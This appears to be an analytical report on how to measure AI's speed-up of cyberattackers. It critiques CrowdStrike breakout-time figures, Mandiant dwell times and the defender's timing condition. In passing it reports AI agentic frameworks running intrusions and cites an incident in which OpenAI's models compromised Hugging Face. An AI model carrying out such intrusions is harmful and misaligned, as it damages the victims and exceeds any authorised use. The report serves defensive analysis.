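# Measuring AI Uplift to Cyberattackers by Time Saved

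## What it means to measure AI's help to attackers in time

In a computer intrusion, an attacker gets into an organisation's network, looks around, moves from machine to machine, and then steals data, locks up files or does other damage. People who investigate break-ins have published timings for these steps for years, and many now say that attackers with artificial intelligence carry out the same steps faster.

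In November 2026, three staff members at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on attacks run with "agentic offensive frameworks". In these software packages, originally built for authorised security testing, an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said none of the weaknesses under attack was new and that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But the agency also said the frameworks work faster than human attackers who lack them, search more thoroughly, learn from failure at once and cost little to run.

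Others agree that AI has not given attackers new methods. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500, all with methods that defenders already knew (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*). Microsoft also found no new attack methods, according to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026).

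A different claim is that AI lets attackers do things they could not do before. The NCSC's December 2026 post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* comes closer to this claim, because it is about the progress of the most advanced AI models. The two posts are compatible, since criminals may not yet be using everything the best models can do.

The two claims need different evidence, though. One well-documented intrusion that no comparable attacker could have managed without AI, given any amount of time, would support the claim that AI gives attackers new abilities. No single case can support the claim that AI makes them faster, because a fast intrusion might have been fast anyway. In practice the claims also overlap. The NCSC's post gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an attacker can now find in minutes.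 Attackers could already search for such keys, but few would have kept searching for years, so a large enough saving in time changes which attacks are worth trying. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) counts both kinds of change, defining AI's added risk as threats that AI has "introduced or amplified".

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the improvement in what an attacker achieves with AI over what the same attacker would achieve without it. Measured in time, uplift is the time saved, T0 − T1, where T0 is the time an attacker would need against a given target without AI and T1 is the time the same attacker would need with it. Only one of these times can be observed in a real intrusion. The other has to be estimated because that attack never happened.

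Writers use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses. For example, the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no comparison between people. In its November post, the NCSC credits the attack frameworks with "an uplift in capability" but denies that their tools offer any new capability.

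The same guidelines warn that an organisation can use AI and perform better without AI having caused the improvement. The people who adopt AI may be more motivated to begin with, and other things may change at the same time. Likewise, if the gangs that took up AI first were already the quickest, their intrusions would look like evidence of uplift even if the AI contributed nothing. The standard remedy is a trial that compares people given the AI system with people who go without it, but incident reports contain no such control group.

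What counts toward T0 matters just as much, because an attacker without AI still has software. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that analysts should ask about "marginal" risk, meaning the risk that a model adds beyond existing technology. In one of their worked cases, the automated search for software flaws, the baseline already includes fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for security testing. On the evidence of early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of openly released models in this area to be low. Models have improved greatly since, so that judgment is out of date, but the method is still sound. At least one AI company uses the same idea in its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold from that policy,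 which the company's model would cross if it gave attackers "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)".

If an old script already moves an intruder from one machine to the next in under a minute, an AI agent that takes just as long saves no time at that step, even if its speed sounds alarming.

The baseline also changes over time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sets its baseline as a world where attackers have no AI, or have AI too weak to solve even the easiest tasks in the tests the paper uses. Its baseline estimates come largely from statistics from the previous two or three years, before AI was common among attackers. This is a reasonable way to start, and perhaps the only practical one, but ordinary attack tools also improve, and criminals reorganise how they divide the work. An attacker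 without AI might therefore be faster in 2026 than in 2022, and comparing AI-assisted attackers in 2026 with a 2022 baseline would wrongly attribute that improvement to AI.

Time saved leaves out some kinds of help. A novice who could never have completed an intrusion alone has no T0 to subtract from. If that novice succeeds with AI in eight hours, the uplift is very large, yet the case may raise the average duration that a security firm reports. Time saved also leaves out gains in scale. An attacker who uses AI to run fifty intrusions at once has gained a great deal, even if each takes as long as before.

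### One timeline, several clocks

Security specialists commonly describe an intrusion with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. Two of them, researching the target and gathering resources, come before the break-in. Initial access is when the intruder gets into the victim's systems. Everything afterwards is post-compromise activity: running programs, keeping a way back in, gaining higher permissions, avoiding notice, stealing passwords, mapping the network, controlling the compromised machines from outside, and moving to other machines (lateral movement). The intruder may then gather data and copy it out of the network (exfiltration) or cause direct damage, such as encrypting files for ransom.

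The published measures are clocks that start and stop at particular events along this line.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Whose speed it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off time | A group gains initial access | That group passes the access to a second group | Attackers |
| Breakout time | Initial access | First lateral movement | Attacker |
| Time to exfiltration | Initial access | Theft of data | Attacker |
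| Dwell time | Initial access | Detection | Defender |
| Containment time | Detection | The intruder can do no further harm | Defender |
| Detection window | Initial access | The harm the attacker intends | Attacker |

Most of these measures start at initial access, but usually nobody is watching at that moment, so investigators have to work out when it happened from whatever records survive. The later events can also vary. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers can repeat categories of activity, skip them or do them in a different order. For example, an intruder who finds valuable data on the first machine may steal it without moving to another, and that intrusion has a time to exfiltration but no breakout time.

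A shorter breakout time is bad for the defender, but a shorter dwell time can be good, since it may mean that somebody noticed the intruder earlier. These measures all differ from a "cyber time horizon", a figure from tests of AI models that gives the length of task a model can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. A time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how quickly the model works.

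### The defender's condition

Whether an attacker's speed is dangerous depends on how quickly the defender responds. The defender prevents the harm if the time to detect the attack (D) plus the time to contain it (C) is less than the time the attacker needs to cause harm (H), or D + C < H.

The idea of measuring security in time is older than AI agents. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed it as P > D + R, where P is how long a protective barrier delays an attacker, D is detection time and R is reaction time. In his example, robbers breaking into a jewellery store assume the police need two minutes to arrive, and the alarm takes about a second to register the break-in. If the shop window offers no resistance, they have about 121 seconds. If the glass would delay them for longer than that, they fail. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017), which dates the concept to 1999, turned it into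 a mathematical model and used public incident data to show how widely detection times vary.

Security teams often turn the condition into fixed targets. CrowdStrike's "1-10-60" rule was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in sixty. Fixed targets are easy to manage by, but they work only if attackers are all about equally fast. In practice, H, D and C all vary from one intrusion to the next, because attackers differ in speed and defenders respond more slowly at night. The useful quantity is therefore the probability that D + C is less than H.

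An invented example shows why average times are a poor guide to how often a security team prevents harm. Suppose a company faces three equally common kinds of intruder, who need 1 hour, 4 hours and 24 hours to do harm. Its security team takes 3 hours to detect and contain an intrusion half the time, and 10 hours the other half. The team never stops the 1-hour intruder in time, stops the 4-hour intruder only when it responds in 3 hours, and always stops the 24-hour intruder. It therefore prevents harm in half of all cases. Comparing the averages would suggest a much better result, because the average intruder needs 9 hours 40 minutes and the average response takes 6 hours 30 minutes.

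If AI halves every intruder's time, to 30 minutes, 2 hours and 12 hours, the team's chance of preventing harm falls from one half to one third. All of that loss comes from the middle intruder. Halving the fastest intruder's time makes no difference because the team was already too slow to stop that intruder. Reports of record-breaking intrusion speeds are therefore weak evidence about how much worse off defenders are.

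*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the general version. Let S(t) be the probability that the attacker has not yet done harm by time t. If the attacker's timing is independent of the defender's, the probability of prevention is the average of S(D + C) over the defender's possible detection times D and containment times C. Suppose also that harm is equally likely to strike at any moment, with an average time to harm of h, and that containment always takes the same time C. The chance of prevention then cannot exceed e^(−C/h), even if detection is instantaneous. If C equals h, this ceiling is about 37%. If AI then halves h and the defender changes nothing, the ceiling drops to about 14%. The defender can raise it only by containing attacks faster. The model also favors the defender by assuming that containment always works once completed.

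The assumption of independence may not hold when attackers use AI. *Defense in Depth* (2019) models the chance of catching an attacker during one stage of an attack as 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is how long the stage lasts and λ is the rate at which defenders discover someone engaged in it. Working faster shortens τ, which gives defenders less time to notice. But the NCSC says that current AI frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, which raises λ. An agent that halves τ but more than doubles λ is more likely to be caught in that stage than the slower human. The NCSC adds that future frameworks may be stealthier. For now, a faster attack is not necessarily harder to detect, so an analyst needs attacker and defender times from the same incidents.

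### Who publishes the times

Much of the public data comes from companies that respond to breaches and also sell defences against them. CrowdStrike introduced breakout time in 2018. Google's Mandiant publishes dwell and hand-off times, and Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, publishes times to exfiltration. These firms have information that hardly anyone else has. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Mandiant's data comes from helping organisations recover from breaches, monitoring clients' networks and researching attackers. Microsoft reports more than 165 trillion security signals a day in its *Digital Defense Report* (2026).

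Vendors also have a commercial interest in the answer. Microsoft's report states that "Attack timelines are compressing" and, in the same passage, advises organisations to defend themselves with AI that connects signals and threat intelligence, a kind of product Microsoft sells. The finding may still be true, but a firm that sells defences has a reason to lead with its most alarming number, and the fastest case of the year is usually more alarming than the median. Saying that attackers are using known methods faster arguably helps sales too, since a vendor can more credibly promise to stop a method it has seen before.

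The selection of cases may be a bigger problem than the incentive. A firm's data covers its own customers and the victims who call it in. The data leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed and many that an organisation's own staff handled quietly. If the mix of customers changes from one year to the next, the average time can change even if no attacker has become faster. The firms also choose the definitions and can drop them. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike, for example, is now moving away from breakout time. Outsiders mostly get an average, a median or a record time, none of which lets them calculate the probability of prevention.

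Government agencies have no products to sell, but their evidence is not fully independent of vendors. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* lists industry knowledge among the sources for the agency's assessments, along with classified intelligence, academic work and open sources. Murray and colleagues also drew on security vendors for their baseline estimates. When a vendor report, an agency assessment and an academic model all indicate that attackers have become faster, they may be based partly on the same cases.

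## CrowdStrike's breakout time, 2018 to 2026

The best-known measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, which runs from initial access to the first lateral movement. When CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, the company reported an average of 1 hour 58 minutes for intrusions in 2017. For 2025 it reported 29 minutes. Between those years the average more than quadrupled before it began to fall, and CrowdStrike changed which attackers it counted. The two figures, which Columbus quotes one after the other, therefore don't by themselves show that attackers became four times as fast in eight years.

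Lateral movement matters to defenders because the first machine an intruder reaches is rarely the one they want. Before moving on, the intruder usually has to explore the network, gain higher permissions and steal passwords. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) argues that the time this takes is a better guide to an attacker's skill than the quality of their tools, because anyone with enough money can buy tools. It also acknowledges that intruders move faster through badly defended networks, so breakout time partly reflects the victim's defenses.

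### The figures year by year

CrowdStrike normally publishes each annual figure early in the following year, so the table goes by when the intrusions happened.

| Year of intrusions | Average breakout time | Attackers covered | Change in time from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 h 58 min | All | – |
| 2018 | 4 h 37 min | All | +135% |
| 2019 | 9 h | All | +95% |
| 2020 | 4 h 28 min | Probably all | −50% |
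| 2021 | 1 h 38 min | Criminals only | Not comparable |
| 2022 | 1 h 24 min | Criminals only | −14% |
| 2023 | 1 h 2 min | Criminals only | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 min | Criminals only | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 min | Criminals only | −40% |

The early rise does not show that individual attackers were slowing down, because the average also depends on who is attacking. In 2018 Russian state hackers averaged just under 19 minutes, North Korean ones 2 hours 20 minutes, Chinese ones 4 hours and criminals nearly 10 hours, according to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* (2019). Suppose state hackers take 3 hours and criminals 10. If the criminals' share of intrusions grows from half to four-fifths, the average rises from 6.5 hours to 8.6, even though neither group has slowed down. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) attributes the 9-hour figure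 to a large increase in the criminal attacks it had seen, and says state hackers were about as fast as before.

The same explanation cannot account for 2020, when the average breakout time halved to 4 hours 28 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021). Criminals carried out 79% of the hands-on intrusions that CrowdStrike could attribute that year, up from 69% the year before, according to its *2021 Global Threat Report* (2021). If criminals had still been slower than other attackers, their larger share should have raised the average. Either criminals became much faster in 2020 or CrowdStrike changed how it calculated the average.

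CrowdStrike seems to have started limiting its average to criminals in 2021. That September, CrowdStrike (2021) announced an average breakout time of 1 hour 32 minutes, "a threefold decrease from 2020". *The Universal Need for Threat Hunting*, a CrowdStrike infographic, gives the same 92 minutes as the average for "eCrime", the company's word for financially motivated attacks. The all-attacker average of 4 hours 28 minutes is 2.9 times as long, so the company was apparently comparing a criminals-only figure with one for all attackers. Every annual average since then has covered only criminals.

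Press reports add some confusion. IT World Canada (2022) described the 98 minutes for 2021 as slightly above the average for 2020. That average cannot be 4 hours 28 minutes, but it may be the 92-minute figure. CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2024 Threat Report* (2024) gives 79 minutes for 2022, but CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2023) gives 84.

The series falls every year from 2021 onwards. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes breakout time as "steadily decreasing over the past five years", which is accurate for a chart that starts in 2021 and so leaves out the 9-hour peak. The only earlier average for criminals alone is nearly 10 hours, for 2018. If CrowdStrike calculated it the same way as the later ones, criminals cut their average breakout time by about five-sixths between 2018 and 2021.

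### Less time or more speed

The fall in breakout time from 48 minutes to 29 is a 40% reduction. CrowdStrike (2026) reported the same change as "a 65% increase in speed". Both numbers are correct, because speed is the inverse of time and 48 divided by 29 is a little over 1.65. When time falls, the percentage increase in speed is always larger than the percentage reduction in time, and it has no upper limit. For example, an attacker who halves their time increases their speed by 100%.

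Comparing percentage changes in time with percentage changes in speed can mislead readers. CrowdStrike's 2026 report describes the change from 2021 to 2025 as "roughly a 70% reduction", which refers to time. The average time fell by 51% from 2021 to 2024 and then by 40% in 2025, but someone who sees the 65% increase in speed for 2025 next to the 70% figure could easily conclude that nearly all the acceleration happened that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Falls to Just One Hour* (2024) reported the move from 84 minutes to 62 as a 35% drop in time, when it was a 26% drop in time and a 35% increase in speed.

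### The average and the fastest case

A CrowdStrike (2022) press release gives a rare indication of how much breakout times vary around the average. In the year to June 2022, criminals' breakout time averaged 84 minutes, but it was under 30 minutes in 30% of their intrusions.

Those two numbers fit a simple pattern in which an intruder who has not yet moved is equally likely to do so at any moment. (*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the same assumption about harm.) Under this pattern, an average of 84 minutes implies that 30% of intruders will move within half an hour. The median would be about 58 minutes, because a minority of slow intrusions pull the average up. The pattern is a reasonable guess, though one matching number does not prove it. For 2025, with an average of 29 minutes, it would mean that half of intruders moved within 20 minutes and about one in eight took more than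 an hour.

Breakout times vary widely even within one country or type of attacker. Dark Reading's *Russia* (2019) noted that some Chinese groups were considerably faster than the four-hour average for China, and CrowdStrike cautioned that the same was true of criminal gangs.

The fastest breakout attracts more attention than the average but is less informative. CrowdStrike's fastest took 7 minutes in 2022, 2 minutes 7 seconds in 2023, 51 seconds in 2024 and 27 seconds in 2025. One reason to expect such a decline is that the company sees more intrusions. Under the pattern above, the expected fastest time among n intrusions is the average divided by n. For a hundred intrusions with an average breakout time of 48 minutes, that is about 29 seconds. A 27-second breakout could therefore easily have occurred in 2024 without the typical intruder working any faster.

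The formula fails for very large numbers of cases, because every real attack takes some minimum time, but the fastest time still tends to fall as cases increase. CrowdStrike counted 60% more hands-on intrusions in 2023 than in 2022. That growth alone would cut the expected fastest time by more than a third.

Timing errors also affect the fastest case more than the average. If investigators date initial access four and a half minutes too late, a five-minute breakout appears to take 30 seconds and may set the record. The same error barely changes an average over hundreds of cases.

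### Which intrusions count

The chart in CrowdStrike's 2026 report shows five average breakout times but not how many intrusions each is based on, so a reader cannot work out how much of a year's change might be chance. CrowdStrike has cited more than 30,000 breach attempts stopped in 2018 and more than 77,000 potential intrusions identified by its hunters in the year to June 2022, but the number of intrusions with a measured breakout time must be smaller.

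The average covers only some of the intrusions in those totals. For its 2018 ranking of attackers, CrowdStrike used only intrusions in which it had detected lateral movement and could tell which group was responsible. The 2021 average covered only cases from which it could derive a time. Requiring attribution excludes many cases. In the year to June 2022, CrowdStrike attributed 43% of hands-on intrusions to criminals, 18% to states and 1% to hacktivists, and left 38% unattributed. Many of the unattributed intrusions were presumably by criminals too, and nobody outside the company knows whether they were faster or slower than the attributed ones.

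Good defence can also lower the average. An intruder ejected before any lateral movement has no breakout time, and slow intruders are the easiest to eject in time. Suppose that intruders would average 84 minutes if left alone, and that defenders eject everyone who has not moved within an hour. The remaining breakouts would all take under 60 minutes and average about 26, even though the attackers were no faster than before. CrowdStrike's service is designed to stop intruders early, so some of the decline from 84 minutes to 29 could reflect its success. To estimate how much, an outsider would need to know how many intrusions ended before lateral movement, and when.

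### A second firm's figures

ReliaQuest, another security company, also measures breakout time in its customers' incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports that the firm's average for 2025 was 34 minutes and its fastest case took four minutes. ReliaQuest described the average as 29% quicker than in 2024. If that means 29% less time, the 2024 average was about 48 minutes, the same as CrowdStrike's. In that case, the comparable drop at CrowdStrike is 40%, rather than the 65% in its headline.

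CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest both report a large drop in breakout time, which is better evidence than a report from one firm. But their figures cannot be combined into a single industry average, because each firm's average would have to be weighted by its number of cases, which the firms don't publish with the figures. The firms also have different customers and may date initial access differently. CrowdStrike's figure covers only attackers it has identified as criminals, whereas ReliaQuest's covers customer incidents generally. Some intrusions may also appear in both sets of data.

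The fastest breakout times vary much more than the averages. The two firms' averages are five minutes apart, but ReliaQuest's record is almost nine times as long as CrowdStrike's 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's average fell by 29% in a year, while its record fell by 85%. A firm with fewer cases would probably have a slower record even if it faced the same attackers.

ReliaQuest, which sells defenses against such attacks, attributes the attackers' speed to automation and AI. One of its executives said that defenders using AI agents contain an intrusion in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours without automation.

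### The 1-10-60 rule

CrowdStrike based its 1-10-60 rule for defenders on breakout time. The rule allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it, and CrowdStrike said the most effective organisations met these limits. The company's wording does not always make clear whether the sixty minutes include the first two steps, so the total is either 60 or 71 minutes. The first published average breakout time was nearly two hours, so a team that kept to the rule would usually have had time to spare.

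The rule was never fast enough for every attacker. CrowdStrike conceded in 2019 that a team that took an hour would often be too late against Russian state hackers, whose breakout time averaged 19 minutes. Few organisations came close to meeting the rule. In a CrowdStrike survey, organisations took 162 hours on average to detect, investigate and contain an incident, and 80% of respondents said that in the past year they had failed to stop intruders from reaching the data they targeted.

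Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Drops to Just 84 Minutes* (2023) shows that CrowdStrike was still recommending 1-10-60 when the average breakout time was 84 minutes. The average fell to 62 minutes the following year, just two minutes above the rule's 60-minute limit, and then to 48 minutes. Meyers told Columbus in 2026 that CrowdStrike had used the rule to set a standard for itself and had concluded that "1-10-60 is kind of dead".

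The 60-minute rule lost value gradually, with no sudden change when the average breakout time fell below an hour. Under the pattern described earlier, a team that always needed exactly 60 minutes would have beaten about 49% of criminal intruders when the average was 84 minutes, 38% when it was 62 and 13% when it was 29. These percentages concern lateral movement rather than harm, and a team that misses the breakout may still stop the theft or encryption that was supposed to follow.

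### CrowdStrike gives up on the measure

In February 2026 Meyers called breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed". On 1 September George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told the company's annual conference that "breakout time is over". He said he had been wrong to call the 27-second case machine speed, because it was "human speed with better tools". Attacks now happened as fast as an AI model can produce output, he said, which left defenders no time. Michael Sentonas, the company's president, said there was "no gap left to measure". Kurtz did not know what next year's report would use instead of breakout time, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026).

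Taken literally, this is not true, because AI agents also need time to move through a network. In a case that CrowdStrike published in October, an agent spent 17 minutes on one part of an intrusion. Kurtz based his claim on a single incident, the compromise of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and he used the same speech to launch a set of AI models for defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026) reported that Krista Case, an analyst, called his framing a wake-up call, although such attacks were not yet happening at scale. Her colleague Dave Vellante recalled that the breakout times in earlier speeches had fallen from two minutes to 72 seconds to 30 seconds. Those are roughly the record times, and he did not mention the averages.

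CrowdStrike has not settled on a successor to breakout time. Meyers was still citing 29 minutes and 27 seconds at the same conference, according to Underhill (2026), in *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026*. In November he told Columbus that the company was still debating the matter internally. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, has suggested "mean time to defense", which is how quickly an organisation protects itself after learning of a weakness or threat. That would be useful, but it measures the defender's speed, so it could not show whether attackers had become faster.

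A better argument for replacing breakout time is that many damaging intrusions involve no lateral movement and so have no breakout time. In August 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) described criminals who take over an employee's single sign-on account, a login that opens many online services, and steal data from those services. One group went from taking over the account to stealing data in under five minutes, without needing to reach a second machine on the victim's network.

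The same can happen on an ordinary office computer. CrowdStrike's 2026 report describes a criminal group that gained access to a workstation at an American law firm and began trying to copy data out about four minutes later. This group takes data only from the first machine and the shared folders it can reach. Its attempts went on for more than 80 minutes, and CrowdStrike's threat hunters detected them before the theft was complete. The headline figure of four minutes is therefore the time until the theft began, and the defenders had considerably longer to prevent most of the harm.

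As more criminals stop moving laterally, breakout time describes a smaller share of intrusions. This could raise or lower the average, depending on whether those criminals had been faster or slower than the rest.

### How much of the decline came before AI agents

Most of the fall in criminals' average breakout time had happened by 2024. The average fell by 69 minutes between 2021 and 2025, 50 of them by 2024. Counting from 2018, when the average was nearly 10 hours, only 19 minutes of the fall came after 2024. The steepest part, from 2018 to 2021, was over before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

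AI agents seem to have contributed little even to the 2025 figure. CrowdStrike's report on that year describes the growth of "direct human-driven attacks", and Kurtz later attributed the year's fastest case to humans. CrowdStrike (2026) also reported that attackers used AI to speed up existing techniques, and counted 89% more attacks by groups that use AI. But that count does not show whether those groups broke out faster than groups without AI. Some uses of AI, such as writing more convincing phishing messages, save time before initial access, which breakout time does not include. Others, such as AI-written scripts for stealing passwords, could shorten breakout time.

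Attackers had other ways to save time. The share of CrowdStrike's detections that involved no malicious software rose from 51% in 2020 to 82% in 2025, as intruders increasingly logged in with real accounts and used the victim's own tools. In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026), Meyers pointed to attackers who get access to powerful systems sooner by tricking staff into granting it, and who exploit gaps between an organisation's security tools.

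Still, 2025 had the largest percentage drop in the criminals-only series. The average had been falling by about 21% a year since 2021. Another drop of that size would have brought it to 38 minutes, and a repeat of 2023's drop, the steepest until then, would have brought it to 35. Instead it fell to 29, six to nine minutes lower than the earlier declines would predict. That gap is about the strongest evidence this series can offer that something new happened in 2025. It is not an estimate of AI's uplift, because three earlier yearly changes make a weak trend and a shift in CrowdStrike's customers or cases could produce a gap of the same size.

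The average breakout time for 2026 would be a better test, because CrowdStrike's hunters saw three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of that year as in the first. CrowdStrike would normally publish that average in its early 2027 report, but Kurtz says the company needs a different measure for that report.

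## Mandiant's dwell time and hand-off time

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the firm's annual report on the break-ins it investigates, puts the median time that intruders went undetected in 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024. But when one criminal group passed its access to another, the median time to the hand-off was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

Both figures can be right because they describe different things. Dwell time covers all kinds of intruders and depends heavily on when someone notices them, while hand-off time covers a small minority of cases and depends on how criminals divide their work. CrowdStrike's breakout time measures how fast an intruder moves through a network, which neither Mandiant figure does.

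### The long fall in dwell time

Median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015, and reached a low of 10 days in 2023. It has risen twice since, first to 11 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) described that rise as the first since the series began, but its table also shows a rise from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017.

| Year | Median dwell time | Intrusions discovered within a week | Intrusions the victim detected itself |
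|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 78 days | 15.0% | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 days | 22.2% | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 35.3% | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 days | 37.4% | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 days | 42.0% | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 43.3% | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 45.1% | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 41.5% | 52% |

Dwell time does not seem to mainly reflect how good organisations are at spotting intruders. The median fell by five days in 2022, even though victims detected far fewer intrusions themselves, and it rose in 2025, when they detected more.

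Mandiant used to interpret shorter dwell times as a sign that organisations were detecting attacks faster. It did so when it reported a median of 21 days for 2021, though it added that a determined attacker needs only a few days (Mandiant, 2022). SecurityWeek objected that dwell time had no consistent relationship with the damage a breach does. It noted that ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt files and demand payment, had a median dwell time of four days in both the Americas and the Europe, Middle East and Africa region. As these attacks became more common, they lowered the overall median.

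### A ransom note stops the clock

Dwell time ends when the victim learns of the intrusion, however that happens. In 2025, 52% of organisations found the evidence themselves, up from 43% the year before. Outside bodies such as the police or security companies alerted another 34%. The remaining 14% heard from the attackers, usually through a ransom note.

Suppose a company would need 20 days to notice an intruder. A ransomware gang gets in, takes 10 days to encrypt the company's files, and leaves a ransom note. The company learns of the intrusion from the note, so the dwell time is 10 days. If the gang learns to do the same work in 5 days, the dwell time halves, even though the company is no better at detecting intruders and has half as long to stop the attack.

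In 2024, ransomware intrusions that victims discovered themselves had been going on for a median of 29 days, compared with five days for those the attackers announced in a note. The likely reason is that fast gangs revealed themselves before most victims had noticed anything, which left mainly slow or dormant intrusions for victims to find. In 2025 the gap was smaller, at 12 days against five.

Ransomware may explain part of the long decline, and the best year to check is 2020, when the median fell from 56 days to 24. Ransomware's share of Mandiant's investigations rose from 14% to 25% that year, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*. SecurityWeek (2021) reported that Mandiant called the surge a "major factor" in the faster detection, along with real improvements by defenders, and that 78% of the ransomware intrusions lasted 30 days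 or less.

Across all cases, the share discovered within 30 days rose from 40.7% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2020. If 78% of ransomware intrusions ended within 30 days in 2019, as in 2020, the share for all other intrusions rose from about 35% to 44%. On that assumption, the growth of ransomware accounts for roughly two-fifths of the overall increase. The rest came from other intrusions ending sooner, which could mean better detection or another change in the kinds of attack.

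The share of intrusions that victims detect themselves is a more direct sign of how well they monitor their systems. It can also change with the mix of cases, since ransomware victims often hear from the attacker first. But in 2025 it rose from 30% to 41% for ransomware and from 47% to 53% for everything else, so a drop in ransomware cases cannot fully explain the increase. The overall share was still lower than in 2017, when it was 62%. The intrusions that victims detected themselves had lasted a median of nine days, only slightly less than the ten days in 2024.

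### Why the median rose in 2025

Different kinds of intrusion have very different dwell times.

| Kind of intrusion | Median in 2024 | Median in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 days | 14 days |
| Ransomware | 6 days | 9 days |
| Ransomware announced by the attacker | 5 days | 5 days |
| Detected by the victim | 10 days | 9 days |
| Reported by an outside body | 26 days | 26 days |
| Espionage | – | 122 days |
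| North Korean IT workers | – | 122 days |

People in the last group use false or stolen identities to get hired, usually for remote technical jobs, and their pay goes to the North Korean government. They want to stay employed for as long as possible. Spies also have good reason to remain unnoticed, whereas extortionists have to reveal the intrusion to get paid.

As with CrowdStrike's early averages, the median can therefore rise without any attacker or defender getting faster or slower. For example, a firm might investigate nine intrusions in one year. Seven are by criminals, discovered after 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 days, and two are by spies, discovered after 100 and 140 days. The median is 11 days. The next year, the firm investigates seven criminal intrusions with the same timings and five by spies, each discovered after more than 100 days. The two middle values are now 13 and 15, so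 the median is 14 days.

Mandiant explains the actual rise from 11 days to 14 in this way, attributing it largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacking groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8%, while ransomware fell from 21% of investigations to 13%. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's blog post launching the report, Kutscher (2026) instead attributes the rise to attackers becoming more sophisticated, particularly at evading defences. That would mean intruders of the same kind had become harder to find.

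In Mandiant's published figures, the share of intrusions discovered within a week fell from 45.1% in 2024 to 41.5% in 2025. Part of the drop came from the decline of ransomware, which tends to be discovered sooner. In 2024, 56.5% of ransomware intrusions were discovered within a week, compared with 42.2% of the others. If only ransomware's share of cases had changed in 2025, the overall figure would have fallen to about 44%, which is a little under a third of the actual drop. The rest came from slower discovery of both ransomware and other intrusions.

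More espionage could explain the slower discovery of non-ransomware intrusions. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the slowdown it explains, because Mandiant reports spies' share of attacking groups, not of intrusions, and one group may be behind many intrusions. The slowdown in discovering ransomware, where the median dwell time rose from six days to nine, is harder to attribute to spies. That rise is also hard to reconcile with the same report's statement that ransomware operators have "collapsed" dwell times from year to year.

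Chance may be enough to explain much of this. The rounded percentages suggest that Mandiant had about 443 cases in 2024, about 92 of them involving ransomware, and about 412 in 2025, about 54 of them involving ransomware. Even if nothing had changed, two random samples of these sizes could easily differ by three or four percentage points in the share discovered within a week. The ransomware medians are even less certain because they come from far fewer cases.

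The direction of the change also differed by region. The median rose from 10 days to 12 in the Americas and from 6 to 15 in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, but fell from 27 to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

One sharp increase in Mandiant's 2026 report may be partly due to a change in classification. The report says that median dwell time rose from 11 days to 25 for intrusions that victims learned about from outside, a category that included ransom notes in the 2024 data. But the median was 26 days in both years when an outside body notified the victim, and it rose only from five days to seven when the attackers did. It is hard to see how the combined median could have more than doubled unless Mandiant grouped the notifications differently.

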